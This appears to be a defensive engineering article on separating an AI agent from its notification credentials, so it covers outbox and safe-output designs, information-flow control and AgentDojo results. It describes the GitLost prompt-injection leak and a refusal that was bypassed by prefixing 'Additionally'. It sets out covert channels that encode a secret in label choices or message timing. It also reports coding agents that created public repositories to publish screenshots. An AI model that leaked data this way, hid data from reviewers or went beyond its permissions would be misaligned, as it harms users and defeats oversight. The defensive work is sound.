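Server software has used the same arrangement for more than twenty years. OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs special privileges for tasks such as using the private key that proves its identity and opening a terminal for each user. The process that handled network traffic from strangers used to run with full administrator rights, so a single programming error could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

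Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided that process in two. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic and, until the user has logged in, can access only an empty folder in which it can't create files. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to its parent, the monitor. The monitor has a table of the requests allowed at each stage of the login, and terminates if it receives any other. The child can request a signature made with the private key, which is all that the login requires, but not the key itself.

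This division limited the damage from known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after it was built. It also reduced how much code needs the most careful review. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

A notifier is a monitor that accepts one kind of request. OpenSSH's monitor can determine whether a password is correct, whereas a notifier can check that a priority is "low", "medium" or "high" but can't tell whether the ticket deserves it.

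### A hook that the harness runs

The simplest variant needs no record. Claude Code can run a hook, a shell command that the user sets up, when a particular event happens. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* begins with a hook that shows a desktop notification with fixed text. The harness can run it about 60 seconds after Claude finishes responding, if the user hasn't typed anything since, or when a permission request has waited about six seconds. The model writes none of the text and affects the timing only indirectly.

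Moving only the sending step into a hook doesn't always protect the credential. A desktop notification needs no credential, but a hook that posts to Slack has to run a script that contains or loads a webhook address, usually on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so the agent could find the address unless the user blocks access to it or stores it under another account.

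Hooks can also receive details of an event, including the arguments of a tool call. If a hook copies those details into its message, the agent regains some control over the text.

### NanoClaw's outbox

NanoClaw, an open-source agent that people talk to through chat apps, passes messages through files. According to NanoClaw's *Architecture*, a host process handles all contact with the chat services, and the agent runs in a separate container for each active session. NanoClaw keeps the chat logins on the host and never makes them available inside a container.

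Each session has two small databases. The host writes incoming messages to one, and the container writes outgoing messages to the other. To send something, the agent wraps its text in a block that names a destination. Text outside the block never leaves the container as a chat message. While the container is running, the host looks for new outgoing messages every second. It checks that the agent may write to the named destination and then delivers the message, giving up after three failed attempts.

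This keeps the chat login away from the agent but leaves the agent more choice than the triage agent's notifier would. The agent writes free text, picks among its permitted destinations, and controls when each message is sent to within about a second. Much of this is unavoidable in a chat product. NanoClaw's *Security model* assumes that planted instructions will eventually succeed, and acknowledges that a hijacked agent could then post an attacker's text in a team channel or leak one conversation into another chat it serves.

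An outbox restricts what an agent can send only if the agent has no other way to send data. By default, NanoClaw's containers also have open internet access, so a hijacked agent could ignore the outbox and send data straight to a stranger's server. NanoClaw offers a lockdown that leaves its credential broker as the only route out, but users have to turn it on.

### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions on tasks that a repository's maintainers describe in a text file. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the system's designers assume that an agent will try to misuse even its legitimate channels. They therefore let the agent only request changes, which a separate job makes after the agent finishes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets out the procedure.

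1. The agent runs with a token that can read from GitHub but not write to it. A proxy holds the key for the AI model.
2. To open an issue, say, the agent calls a tool. The small server behind the tool checks the form of the request and adds it as a line to a file. It doesn't open the issue itself.
3. When the agent's job ends, GitHub Actions stores the file as an artifact, its term for a file that one job leaves for another.
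4. A detection job examines the file for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can stop the process.
5. A job with write permission downloads the file, validates the requests and carries out those that pass.

The job in the last step validates requests in a fixed order. It checks each request's structure, counts the requests, cleans the text, filters links, checks the target repository and resolves references between requests. It may make the change on GitHub only after completing this validation. The job should have only the permissions its task needs, so a job that opens issues can't change code.

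By default, an agent can open one issue and post one comment per run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists higher limits for some other actions and no limit for code-scanning alerts. A run that exceeds a limit loses its whole batch of actions. This stops floods of spam, but it also lets a hijacked agent suppress its own report by exceeding a limit.

The destination depends on the workflow's settings. A request that targets an existing issue normally applies to the one that started the workflow, and the agent can pick another only if the workflow's author permits any target. For the project trackers Linear and Jira, the author fixes different things. In Linear, the author sets the team that receives new issues and the issue that receives comments. In Jira, the author sets only the site, and the agent supplies the project or issue. Jira's access rules therefore matter more, because a hijacked agent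 could post private data in a project that outsiders can read.

The cleaning step removes dangerous patterns from the text, and the filter redacts links and images from domains that the workflow doesn't allow. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that the same list of domains controls the agent's network access. So when a team adds a domain to let the agent download from it, they also allow links to that domain in the agent's output.

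An earlier step searches the agent's files for the workflow's own secrets and masks all but the first three characters. It looks for exact values, so it would miss a key that the agent has encoded or one that it found in the repository. The detection job might catch either, but it normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, so some planted text could fool both. GitHub excludes covert channels from its threat model and gives no figures for how often attacks get past these checks.

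### A Slack message from a separate job

GitHub's built-in requests don't include posting to Slack, but maintainers can add a custom job for it. The first example in GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* is close to what the triage agent needs. An agent summarises each new issue and calls a tool named slack-notify. After the agent finishes, a separate job that holds the webhook address posts the summary.

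The agent can't read the webhook address or change the channel, and its message isn't sent until the run is over. But the message is still free text, and the example sets no length limit. The job also leaves link previews on, so a hostile link would leak data unless an earlier step had removed it.

A maintainer can make the custom jobs stricter than this by declaring a field as a choice, which limits the agent to a list of predefined values. If every field is a choice, the job can write the whole message from a template. However, another example on the same page lets the agent enter a Slack channel name as free text. That example only writes to a log, but a maintainer who used the same fields in a job that posts messages would let the agent choose the recipient again.

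| | Claude Code hook | NanoClaw | GitHub's slack-notify job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the credential is | Often in the same user account as the agent | In the host process | In a separate job |
| Who picks the destination | The user | The agent, from a permitted list | The maintainer |
| When the message goes out | After a listed event | Within about a second of the agent writing it | After the agent has finished |
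| Who writes the text | The user | The agent | The agent |

None of the three is best in every row. For the triage agent, the team can combine GitHub's delayed sending with the hook's fixed wording, and replace the agent's prose with a few checked values.

### Keeping the notifier's settings out of reach

A notifier loses its value if the agent, or an attacker who has hijacked the agent, can edit the notifier's code, settings or template. An attacker could change the destination by editing the settings, or make the notifier reveal its credential by editing the code.

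Claude Code's startup flaw was of this kind. It let a stranger's repository run a command before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The command was a hook in the repository's settings file, which gives everyone on a project the same configuration.

*Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, by the security researcher Nizry, describes this problem with hooks and with a setting that names a script for fetching an API key. Nizry also found a route through git, the program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code ran a git command at startup, and a repository's git settings can name a program for git to run during that command. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it no longer ran that command before the question, but a later version still ran other git commands first, and Nizry used one of them to start a program. Version 2.0.71, from December 2025, fixed these flaws.

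Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe related flaws they reported from July 2025 onwards. In their test, a hook ran only after the user had agreed to trust the folder, but the trust prompt didn't mention hooks. Nizry tested a different kind of hook, apparently in a different version, so both accounts may be right. Donenfeld and Vanunu also found that a project's settings could start an MCP server before the user could answer the prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency, lists version 1.0.111 as the fix for code that ran before the user consented.

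Their last finding is the most relevant to a notifier. A repository's settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests to the model, and Claude Code made some of those requests, with the user's API key, before the user had answered. The attacker would have received the key without running any code on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed this flaw in December 2025. A notifier that took its server's address from a file in the repository could similarly send its bot token to whoever had edited that file.

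Anthropic recommends treating a project's settings like a request from the internet. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent, but that doesn't solve the problem for the triage agent, because the team trusts its own repository. The danger is that the agent changes a file during its run.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes how that could happen. Claude Code's sandbox made one settings file read-only but didn't protect another if that file was missing at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could create that file with a hook in it. Claude Code would then run the hook the next time it started, outside the sandbox and with the host's privileges. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw.

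A missing file is less dangerous in NanoClaw. NanoClaw keeps the list of extra folders that a container may use in a file outside the project, where no agent can reach it, and allows none if the file is missing. NanoClaw also gives each agent a read-only copy of its own configuration.

GitHub had to guard against the git trick that Nizry used. The server that records an agent's code changes holds a GitHub token and runs git in folders the agent can edit, so an agent could plant git settings there that start a program of its choice. To find the right repository safely, the server first checks a list of repositories that the workflow's compiler produced before the agent ran. The only git command it runs during the search reads a single setting and starts no other program.

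The triage team should run its notifier under a separate account or on another machine, and keep the template and every script the notifier loads in folders that the agent's account can't write to. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to read the credential. If the notifier updates itself from the project's repository, anyone who can merge code there can change it, so the team should install updates by hand or keep the notifier in its own repository.

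### Records and replies

Even a well-protected notifier reads a file written by a program that an attacker may control. NanoClaw's host process once trusted that file too much. Hinotoi-agent (2026), a contributor to the project, describes the flaw and the fix in *prevent host file read/delete via container-controlled outbox paths*.

An agent in NanoClaw can attach files to a message by saving them in the message's folder and listing their names. The host joined each name to the folder's path and read whatever file was there. A name could contain "../" to reach other folders, or refer to a symbolic link that pointed elsewhere. A hijacked agent could therefore make the host read a file outside the container's reach and send it as an attachment. The agent could also manipulate the message's identifier in a similar way to make the host delete a folder after delivery.

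This was another confused deputy, because the host used its own permissions to follow the agent's instructions. In one respect, the outbox had given the agent more power than it would have had without one. The project accepted a fix on 30 April 2026 that allows only plain file names, rejects links, and checks that each file is in the message's folder. A follow-up added the same protection for files sent to the agent, since a compromised agent could redirect those too.

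A notifier with no attachments avoids this problem, but it still has to handle text safely. If it pasted a value from the record into a shell command, a stranger could write a value that the shell would run. GitHub's Slack example uses a tool that escapes special characters before it builds the message.

Replies to the agent need the same caution as the messages it sends. If the system passes Slack replies to the nightly summary back to the agent as instructions from the team, anyone who can post in the channel, including someone with a leaked webhook, can direct the agent. Delivery confirmations can also bring outside text to the agent, because an error message from the chat service may contain text that somebody else wrote. GitHub's tool returns only an identifier confirming that it has recorded the request, and doesn't report whether the later job succeeded.

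Some products need to let people reply to the agent. NanoClaw treats every incoming message as untrusted and lets its owner decide which senders may reach the agent. Messages from refused senders don't enter the prompt, even as background. GitHub lets people redirect an agent during a run by commenting on a special issue with the word "steer", and the agent's prompt includes an instruction to read those comments. In public repositories, GitHub by default shows the agent only content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. But a triage agent has to read strangers' tickets, and a team that relaxes the filter to allow this may let strangers' steering comments through as well.

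The triage agent doesn't need this feature. A maintainer who wants more work done can start a new run and write the instruction there.

### The triage agent rebuilt

The team now divides the night's work among separate programs. At midnight a fetcher, which has no access to private code, saves the new tickets and the pages they link to. It also gives the notifier a list of the ticket numbers. Another program places a copy of the private repository in the agent's workspace. The agent then starts with no network access except to its model provider, through a broker that holds the key. It reads the tickets and the code and writes one record, like this one:

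```
{
  "tickets": [
    {"number": 412, "type": "bug",
     "priority": "high", "area": "login"},
    {"number": 413, "type": "question",
     "priority": "low", "area": "manual"}
  ]
}
```

The record contains no date, channel or link, because the notifier can supply those itself. At seven in the morning, after the agent has stopped, the notifier opens the file and checks it.

| Part of the record | What the notifier requires | What this prevents |
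|---|---|---|
| The file | An ordinary file of at most 50 kilobytes, not a link to another file | Access to other files, and records large enough to overload the notifier |
| The structure | Valid JSON with exactly these fields | Extra fields with free text |
| number | Every number on the fetcher's list, once each | Invented numbers, and tickets that the agent leaves out |
| type | "bug", "request", "question" or "spam" | Any other text |
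| priority | "low", "medium" or "high" | Any other text |
| area | One of 12 names in the notifier's settings | Any other text |

If the record passes, the notifier sorts the tickets by number and fills in the template:

```
Triage for 4 December: 2 new tickets
412: bug, high priority, login
413: question, low priority, manual
```

It adds a link to each ticket in the team's own tracker, turns previews off and posts the message through the webhook. If any check fails, it posts only that there was no valid report, and saves the rejected record in a log for the maintainers. It never copies rejected text into Slack, since that would undo the check. The maintainers should open the log in a program that shows plain text and loads nothing from the internet.

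Suppose the stranger now files the ticket with the hidden instruction. The workspace no longer contains the API key, but somebody has left a password in the repository. The agent follows the instruction, finds the password and adds it to the record in a field called "note". The notifier rejects the record, and the team learns in the morning that something went wrong. The notifier also rejects the record if the agent puts the password in the "area" field. The agent can't send the password directly to the stranger's server either, because the proxy allows only requests to the model provider.

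The stranger can still get the agent to call a serious bug "spam" or give a trivial one high priority. Both values are valid, so a format check can't detect the error. A maintainer who opens the ticket will probably notice it, so the team shouldn't let another program close tickets based on the record alone.

The team also loses the old summary, which explained each bug in a few sentences and pointed to the relevant code. The agent can put this explanation in a separate file for the maintainers to read alongside the log, but they have to go and look for it. The team could instead add a field for the name of a source file and have the notifier check it against a list of the files in the repository. This would make the Slack message more useful but would also give a hijacked agent thousands of valid names to choose from, and each choice can carry data.

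## What a separated notification can still leak

The rebuilt triage agent can't choose the sender, destination or timing of the nightly message, but it still chooses most of the values in it. In more open designs, such as GitHub's slack-notify job, the agent writes the whole text. An attacker who hijacks the agent can encode private data in those values or that text. The remaining risk depends on how much data the agent can fit into its messages, and on whether the attacker can see them or trigger a request from wherever they appear.

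In July 2026 the security firm Noma published GitLost, an attack on a system that posts the agent's output in a separate step. The agent could write long passages that anyone could read.

### GitLost

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent only requests a comment, and a separate job posts it. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how Noma got private data out through such a comment. Noma used a workflow with these settings:

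- It started when somebody assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could request a comment in reply.
- The agent could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as if a vice-president of sales were following up just after meeting a customer. Its requests included a question about the README file, a project's introductory document, in a private repository. A GitHub automation assigned the issue, and the assignment started the workflow. The agent fetched the README files from both repositories and put their contents in its reply. The posting job published the reply under the issue, where anyone could read it.

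Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot at first refused the bare instruction but complied when it began with "Additionally". Noma attributes this to the word making the instruction look like a continuation of the existing task. Levi tried several variations and gives no success rate, so the word may matter less than the headlines suggested.

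The test exposed only Noma's own data. Levi says that the attack also worked when other events started the workflow.

### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights described the workflow as misconfigured. GitHub's documentation supports parts of both descriptions.

| Setting | GitHub's default | Noma's test |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the agent can read | The workflow's own, and public ones | Other private repositories too |
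| Further limit on those repositories | None | None that stopped the read |
| Who can start the workflow | People with write permission | An automation that assigned the issue |
| Where a comment goes | The issue that started the workflow | The same, and the issue was public |

According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent can read other private repositories only if a maintainer adds a token or a GitHub App, an identity for software, that has access to them. A workflow with default settings would therefore not have leaked the README. But once the maintainer adds the token, the setting for which repositories the agent can access defaults to "all", meaning everything the token can open. A maintainer who wants the agent to read one shared library may expose every other private project. Changing that setting to "public" or "current" would have stopped the leak, and so would a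 token limited to repositories the team was willing to publish.

The rule in GitHub's *Security Best Practices* about who can start a workflow gave little protection here. It seems to have applied to the automation that assigned the issue, not to the person who wrote the issue.

In March, GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced a default filter on authors that might have stopped a real stranger. Noma was testing its own repositories, so the issue may have come from an account that the filter allowed. The filter runs in the server behind the agent's GitHub tools, so text that a workflow puts into the prompt by another route would bypass it.

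The checks on outgoing requests had little to detect, because the agent stayed within its limit of one comment and a README normally contains neither credentials nor malicious code. The workflow needed a rule that compared the text's source with its destination, to keep private material out of public comments.

GitHub had anticipated this kind of leak in March, when its description of the security design listed public issues and comments among the places where a hijacked agent might leak secrets. But it also promoted work across several repositories. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in June, it quoted a customer at the car retailer Carvana who praised the product for "changes that span multiple repositories". A maintainer who gave an agent access to several repositories was therefore using an advertised feature.

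GitHub said little about the attack in public. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the company had not answered questions from The Register or added a note that Noma proposed for the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, says GitHub later updated its documentation, but Noma considers the design flaw still present. Callahan's *GitLost* (2026), which seems to be AI-written, adds that GitHub issued no CVE or security advisory.

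GitHub also changed the product's code. Its *feat* (2026), merged six days after Noma's report, lets maintainers declare that they want private data to flow into public places. Without that declaration, the gateway between the agent and its tools applies default limits on such flows. Maintainers can exempt particular tool servers, but strict mode, which is on by default, rejects a blanket exemption. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and the gateway's specification already contained the limits, so GitHub may have planned them earlier.

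GitLost was a misconfiguration that the product made too easy. The maintainer had to grant the private access, but GitHub had designed the system on the assumption that attackers would hijack agents, so adding one token should not have been enough to let an agent publish private files. A better default is to require maintainers to declare that an agent may both read private files and publish.

### How much a message can carry

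As with link choices, an agent that picks one of N messages reveals at most log₂ N bits. The table applies this limit to the random 20-character key, which has about 119 bits, and lists the most restrictive design first.

| Message | Most data in one message | Messages needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| "Finished", always sent at the same time | 0 bits | The key can't leak this way |
| "Finished" or "failed", at a fixed time | 1 bit | 120 |
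| One of three statuses and a count from 0 to 999 | 11.6 bits | 11 |
| Free text to a private Slack channel | 40,000 characters | 1 |
| Free text in a public GitHub issue | 65,000 characters | 1 |

Few teams would want the first design, because they need to hear when a run fails. A hijacked agent can usually make its own run fail, so it can leak one bit per run. The timing of the message can leak much more. If the notifier reports as soon as the agent finishes, and the agent can finish in any minute of an eight-hour night, the agent has 480 choices, or 8.9 bits. An observer who sees the exact times could collect the key in 14 nights.

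The third design might use the statuses "done", "partly done" and "failed", followed by the number of tickets. That makes 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 possible messages, and

log₂ 3,000 ≈ 11.6 bits.

Since 119 / 11.6 is about 10.3, the key needs at least 11 messages, or 11 nights for a nightly report. The agent could avoid converting the key into a large number by sending one character a night, but that would take 20 nights. It couldn't encode every pair of characters in a single message, because there are 62 × 62 = 3,844 pairs and only 3,000 messages available.

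The team can reduce the notification's capacity to leak data without removing any information from it. In the rebuilt system, the fetcher already has the ticket count, so the notifier can fill it in instead of the agent. The agent then chooses only the status, which carries 1.6 bits, so leaking the key takes at least 76 messages. If the agent did supply the count, an unusual value could reveal the attack, since 847 tickets would look odd to a team that usually gets five.

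An agent that can write free text doesn't need any of this. It can put the whole key in one paragraph, either openly or in disguise. A GitHub issue of 65,000 characters can hold 3,250 such keys, and according to GitHub, an agent can by default also attach up to ten files of one megabyte each. If a workflow's author doesn't list any permitted outputs, GitHub lets the agent create one issue. In a public repository, the default is therefore the most open design in the table, and an author who wants something narrower has to turn issue creation off or choose another output.

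The rebuilt triage report takes every value from a fixed list, but it can still leak a secret. For each ticket, the agent picks one of 4 types, 3 priorities and 12 areas, which gives 144 combinations, or 7.2 bits. A random 20-character password left in the repository would fit into the entries for 17 tickets. With 20 tickets, the agent could simply use one entry per character. The stranger decides how many tickets to file, so the whole password could leak in one night, in a single message.

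The optional source-file field would speed up the leak. In a repository with about 4,000 files, it adds 12 bits per ticket, so seven tickets would be enough to leak the password. The team could limit how many tickets from new accounts go into each night's report, but a patient attacker could spread the tickets over several nights.

### Who can see the message

The password encoded in those 20 entries goes to the team's private Slack channel. The stranger can't read the channel, and the message contains no link that would send the data out. A maintainer might notice that the priorities make no sense. The stranger learns almost nothing, except perhaps by seeing which tickets the maintainers answer first.

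That changes if the team adds the type, priority and area that the agent already chooses for every ticket to the public tickets as labels. The stranger can then read the password, encoded in the labels on their own tickets, even though the agent has sent no free text and every label is on the approved list. A few fixed codes in public can be more dangerous than a long summary in a private channel, so the order in the table is a guide only to content, not to risk.

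Before allowing free text in a private channel, the team should check who belongs to it, including guests, and which programs read it. For example, an agent that reads the private channel might repeat its contents when answering questions in a public support channel. The team must also make sure that displaying a message doesn't trigger a request to an outside server, as happened when Copilot Cowork wrote to its own user.

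Private places can also become public later. When a team makes an old repository public, its issues and comments become public too, including any data that an agent encoded in them years before.

### What a narrower message costs

Someone who receives only "finished" has to open the workspace to find out whether anything needs attention. If nothing does on most nights, people may stop looking, and a serious bug can then go unnoticed for days. With a count of high-priority tickets, they at least know when to look. But the team set up the triage agent to get a few sentences on each bug, which a short code can't provide.

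An agent may also look for another way to deliver what its user asked for. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a case that affected more than 300 organisations, with billing records among the images. According to *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026), developers had asked their coding agents to show how things looked before and after a change. The agents used GitHub's command-line tool, which could add text to a pull request but not images. So they created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull requests.

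No attacker or planted text was involved. The security company Glow, which discovered the images, reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory. The agent had reasoned that reviewers could see the images only if it hosted them elsewhere.

Companies had trouble spotting these leaks. In 93 percent of cases the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, which checks on the company's own repositories would miss. Tools that scan for leaked passwords would also miss those in images, because they read only text.

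The agents could do this because their permission to create public repositories gave them a second way to send data out. A narrow notification would not have prevented this and might have encouraged it. A team that restricts what an agent can send therefore has to close the other routes too. It should also provide a private place for the details, so that the agent can finish its job without a workaround.

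### Compromises

One option is to keep the details behind a login. The notifier posts the fixed codes and a link that it builds itself, which opens the agent's full report on a page only the team can access. Maintainers can read the report with one extra click. The page has to display the report as plain text, because loading images would leak data as it does in a chat window. The login must also check that the user belongs to the team rather than accept any GitHub account, since the stranger could create one.

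Another option is to let an agent write freely only when everything it has read comes from people the team trusts. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a GitHub filter that serves this purpose. The filter chooses what to show an agent based on the author's relationship to the repository and whether maintainers have vetted the item. This is harder to evade than a search for suspicious wording, because attackers can reword their text or split it across several fields but can't easily change who they are. The filter can still fail if a trusted colleague pastes in a stranger's text or approves a ticket without seeing the instructions hidden in it.

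The triage agent can't use this option, because its job is to read strangers' tickets. The team could instead split the work between two agents. The first reads the tickets and writes a few sentences on each bug. It has no access to private code, so it has no private data to leak and its text can be long. The second reads both the tickets and the code, but fills in only the coded fields. This restores most of the team's old summary, though the prose can no longer point to the relevant private code. The notifier still has to remove links from the prose, because a stranger could use them to send the team to a fake sign-in page.

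It is safest for a person to release each public post. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma recommends limiting what agents can disclose in public, particularly when they reply to issues. GitHub's safe outputs can publish automatically, but their staged mode only produces a preview, which a maintainer could read before posting the reply by hand.

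Approval is more likely to work here than for an agent's individual actions, because there are fewer posts to read and no run is held up during the review. In Noma's test, a reviewer would have seen the private README in the draft. But in a large organisation, a public repository's maintainer may never have seen the private one, and could mistake a few paragraphs about an internal project for an ordinary helpful reply. A reviewer also can't see data the agent has hidden in its choice of words or labels. If the agent has read both private files and strangers' tickets, the team could have it suggest a reply only in private and let a maintainer write the public one from scratch.

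## Tracking private data from source to message

The small team loses its written summary when the notifier sends only fixed codes, a limit needed because the notifier can't detect whether a sentence hides private data. Software can avoid judging sentences by recording what the agent read before writing. An agent that has read only public tickets can't reveal the private code. Once it has also read the private repository, any sentence it writes might contain some of the code in disguise, so the software should treat the whole text as private.

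Computer scientists call this kind of tracking information-flow control. Each piece of data has a label, and whatever a program computes from the data inherits the label. Keeping these labels up to date is called taint tracking. A check of these labels could have prevented GitLost, in which an agent copied a private README into a public comment.

### Labels and the two rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The first is trust, and data is untrusted if a stranger could have written or altered it. The second is secrecy, which can be a list of the people who may read the data. When software combines two pieces of data, the labels combine too:

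(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

Here t is the trust level and R is the set of permitted readers. The result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Priya emails Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, emails Alex a question. Alex's agent reads both messages and drafts a reply to Marco. The permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} for Priya's email and {Alex, Marco} for Marco's. Only Alex is in both sets, so the agent can't send the draft to Marco without asking.

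A model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because software can't reliably tell which parts the model used. Before each tool call, the software applies one or both of two rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) names them as follows.

- **Trusted action:** the call may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it.
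- **Permitted flow:** the call may send data only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers.

Kolluri and colleagues' system requires actions with serious consequences, such as changing a file, to satisfy the first rule. A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. If no stranger's text was involved, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user wanted to share the data.

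Under that assumption, an agent can still leak data by mistake. The coding agents that published 13,000 internal screenshots were working on their own users' requests, so the trusted-action rule would probably have allowed the uploads. Applying the permitted-flow rule to every outgoing call would have stopped them, but it would also interrupt sharing that users intended.

### What the triage agent may still send

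Suppose the team consists of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and only they may read the private repository, which is trusted. Anyone may read a public ticket, which is untrusted. Once the triage agent has read both, its prompt is untrusted and only the three team members may read it.

| Attempted call | Who would receive the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary to the private Slack channel | Ana, Ben and Chloe | Allowed |
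| The same summary after a guest joins the channel | The team and the guest | Blocked |
| Reply on the public ticket | Everyone | Blocked |
| Request for a page that the ticket links to | Whoever runs the server | Blocked |
| Change to a file in the private repository | The team | Blocked, because a stranger's text may have influenced it |

The team again gets a prose summary, including references to the relevant code. A hijacked agent could still put a password in the summary, but only people who can already read the repository would see it. The agent could also include false claims, since the rules don't check whether text is true.

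The agent could have replied on the public ticket before it opened the repository, because everything in its prompt was still public. After opening the repository, it can't reply in public until it restarts with an empty prompt.

The software also needs an accurate list of recipients. In Microsoft's example policy for Teams, the policy engine looks up the channel's current members before each message. A Slack webhook can't list members, so the team would need another credential to do that and would need to keep it outside the workspace. Links can add recipients too, so Microsoft suggests treating a displayed link to any unapproved host as a public channel.

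### The Rule of Two as a coarse version

With Meta's Agents Rule of Two, designers answer similar questions once, when they design the agent, so the rule needs no labels or tracking. The triage agent combines untrusted text, private data and outside communication, so the rule requires a person to check even the summary for Ana, Ben and Chloe, which the label rules would allow.

Meta does permit an agent to switch during a session if the switch only goes one way. For example, an agent can research on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The rebuilt triage system similarly fetches all linked pages before the agent sees any private code.

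Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but not enough. It argues that removing a property limits what the agent can do, while human approval puts the burden on users, who often fail at it. Meta itself warns that a user may confirm a request blindly.

The diagram published with the rule also overstated how safe the rule makes an agent, because it labelled every pair of properties "Safe". An agent with no private data can still send spam or vandalise a public page on a stranger's instructions. Meta is more careful in the text, where it promises only to avoid the most serious consequences of planted instructions.

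### Two models and a program

An agent becomes untrusted as soon as it reads a stranger's ticket directly, and the trusted-action rule then blocks much of its work. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models to avoid this. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model refers to the variable by name without seeing its contents.

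Then planted text can't add a step to the plan, but it can still corrupt the data. If the plan is to find Bob's address in some notes and send him a document, text that a stranger planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds labels to catch this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works.

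1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, keeping the results out of the privileged model's prompt.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value of a set type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries these records over to anything computed from the value.
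5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their records. Each policy is a Python function that allows or refuses the call.

In Bob's case, the record shows that the address came from untrusted notes, so a policy can refuse to send the document there.

### How FIDES hides and reveals data

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible system called FIDES. Its planning model works in the usual loop, choosing one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. The software keeps a label for everything in the model's prompt.

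When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the prompt's label. If adding a part would make the prompt less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores that part in a variable. It shows the model the rest. For an email, the model might see the date but only variable names for the subject and body. The model can pass those variables to other tools, and the software fills in their contents when it makes the call.

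When the next step depends on the hidden text, the model can open the variable, but its prompt then takes on the variable's label. Or it can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The software forces the answer into a fixed type and adds the type to the label. A policy can let a yes-or-no answer influence an action that a free-text answer couldn't, because one bit can't contain a planted instruction.

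For the triage agent, the quarantined model could choose "bug", "request", "question" or "spam" without the planner reading the ticket. FIDES applies this restriction where data enters the agent's plan, whereas the notifier's format check applies a similar one where data leaves.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work. It has 36 attacker goals and 97 user tasks in four settings: a workspace with email and files, travel booking, banking and Slack. Each attack run pairs a task with a goal and plants the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

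Costa and colleagues ran three agents on GPT-4o, with and without the label rules. The completion figures below are simple averages of their results across the four settings, from runs without attacks. The "hide everything" agent passes variables between tools but can never read the variables' contents.

| Agent | Successful attacks, rules off | Successful attacks, rules on | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on |
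|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Hide everything | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The rules stopped every attack for all three agents, but they halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. FIDES recovered some of that loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

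The zeros depend partly on the researchers' choices. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a real team must label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. They also discounted a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks. In some of these, the software blocked the harmful call, but in others the agent sent a Slack message that the policy allowed.

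CaMeL's published results look better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

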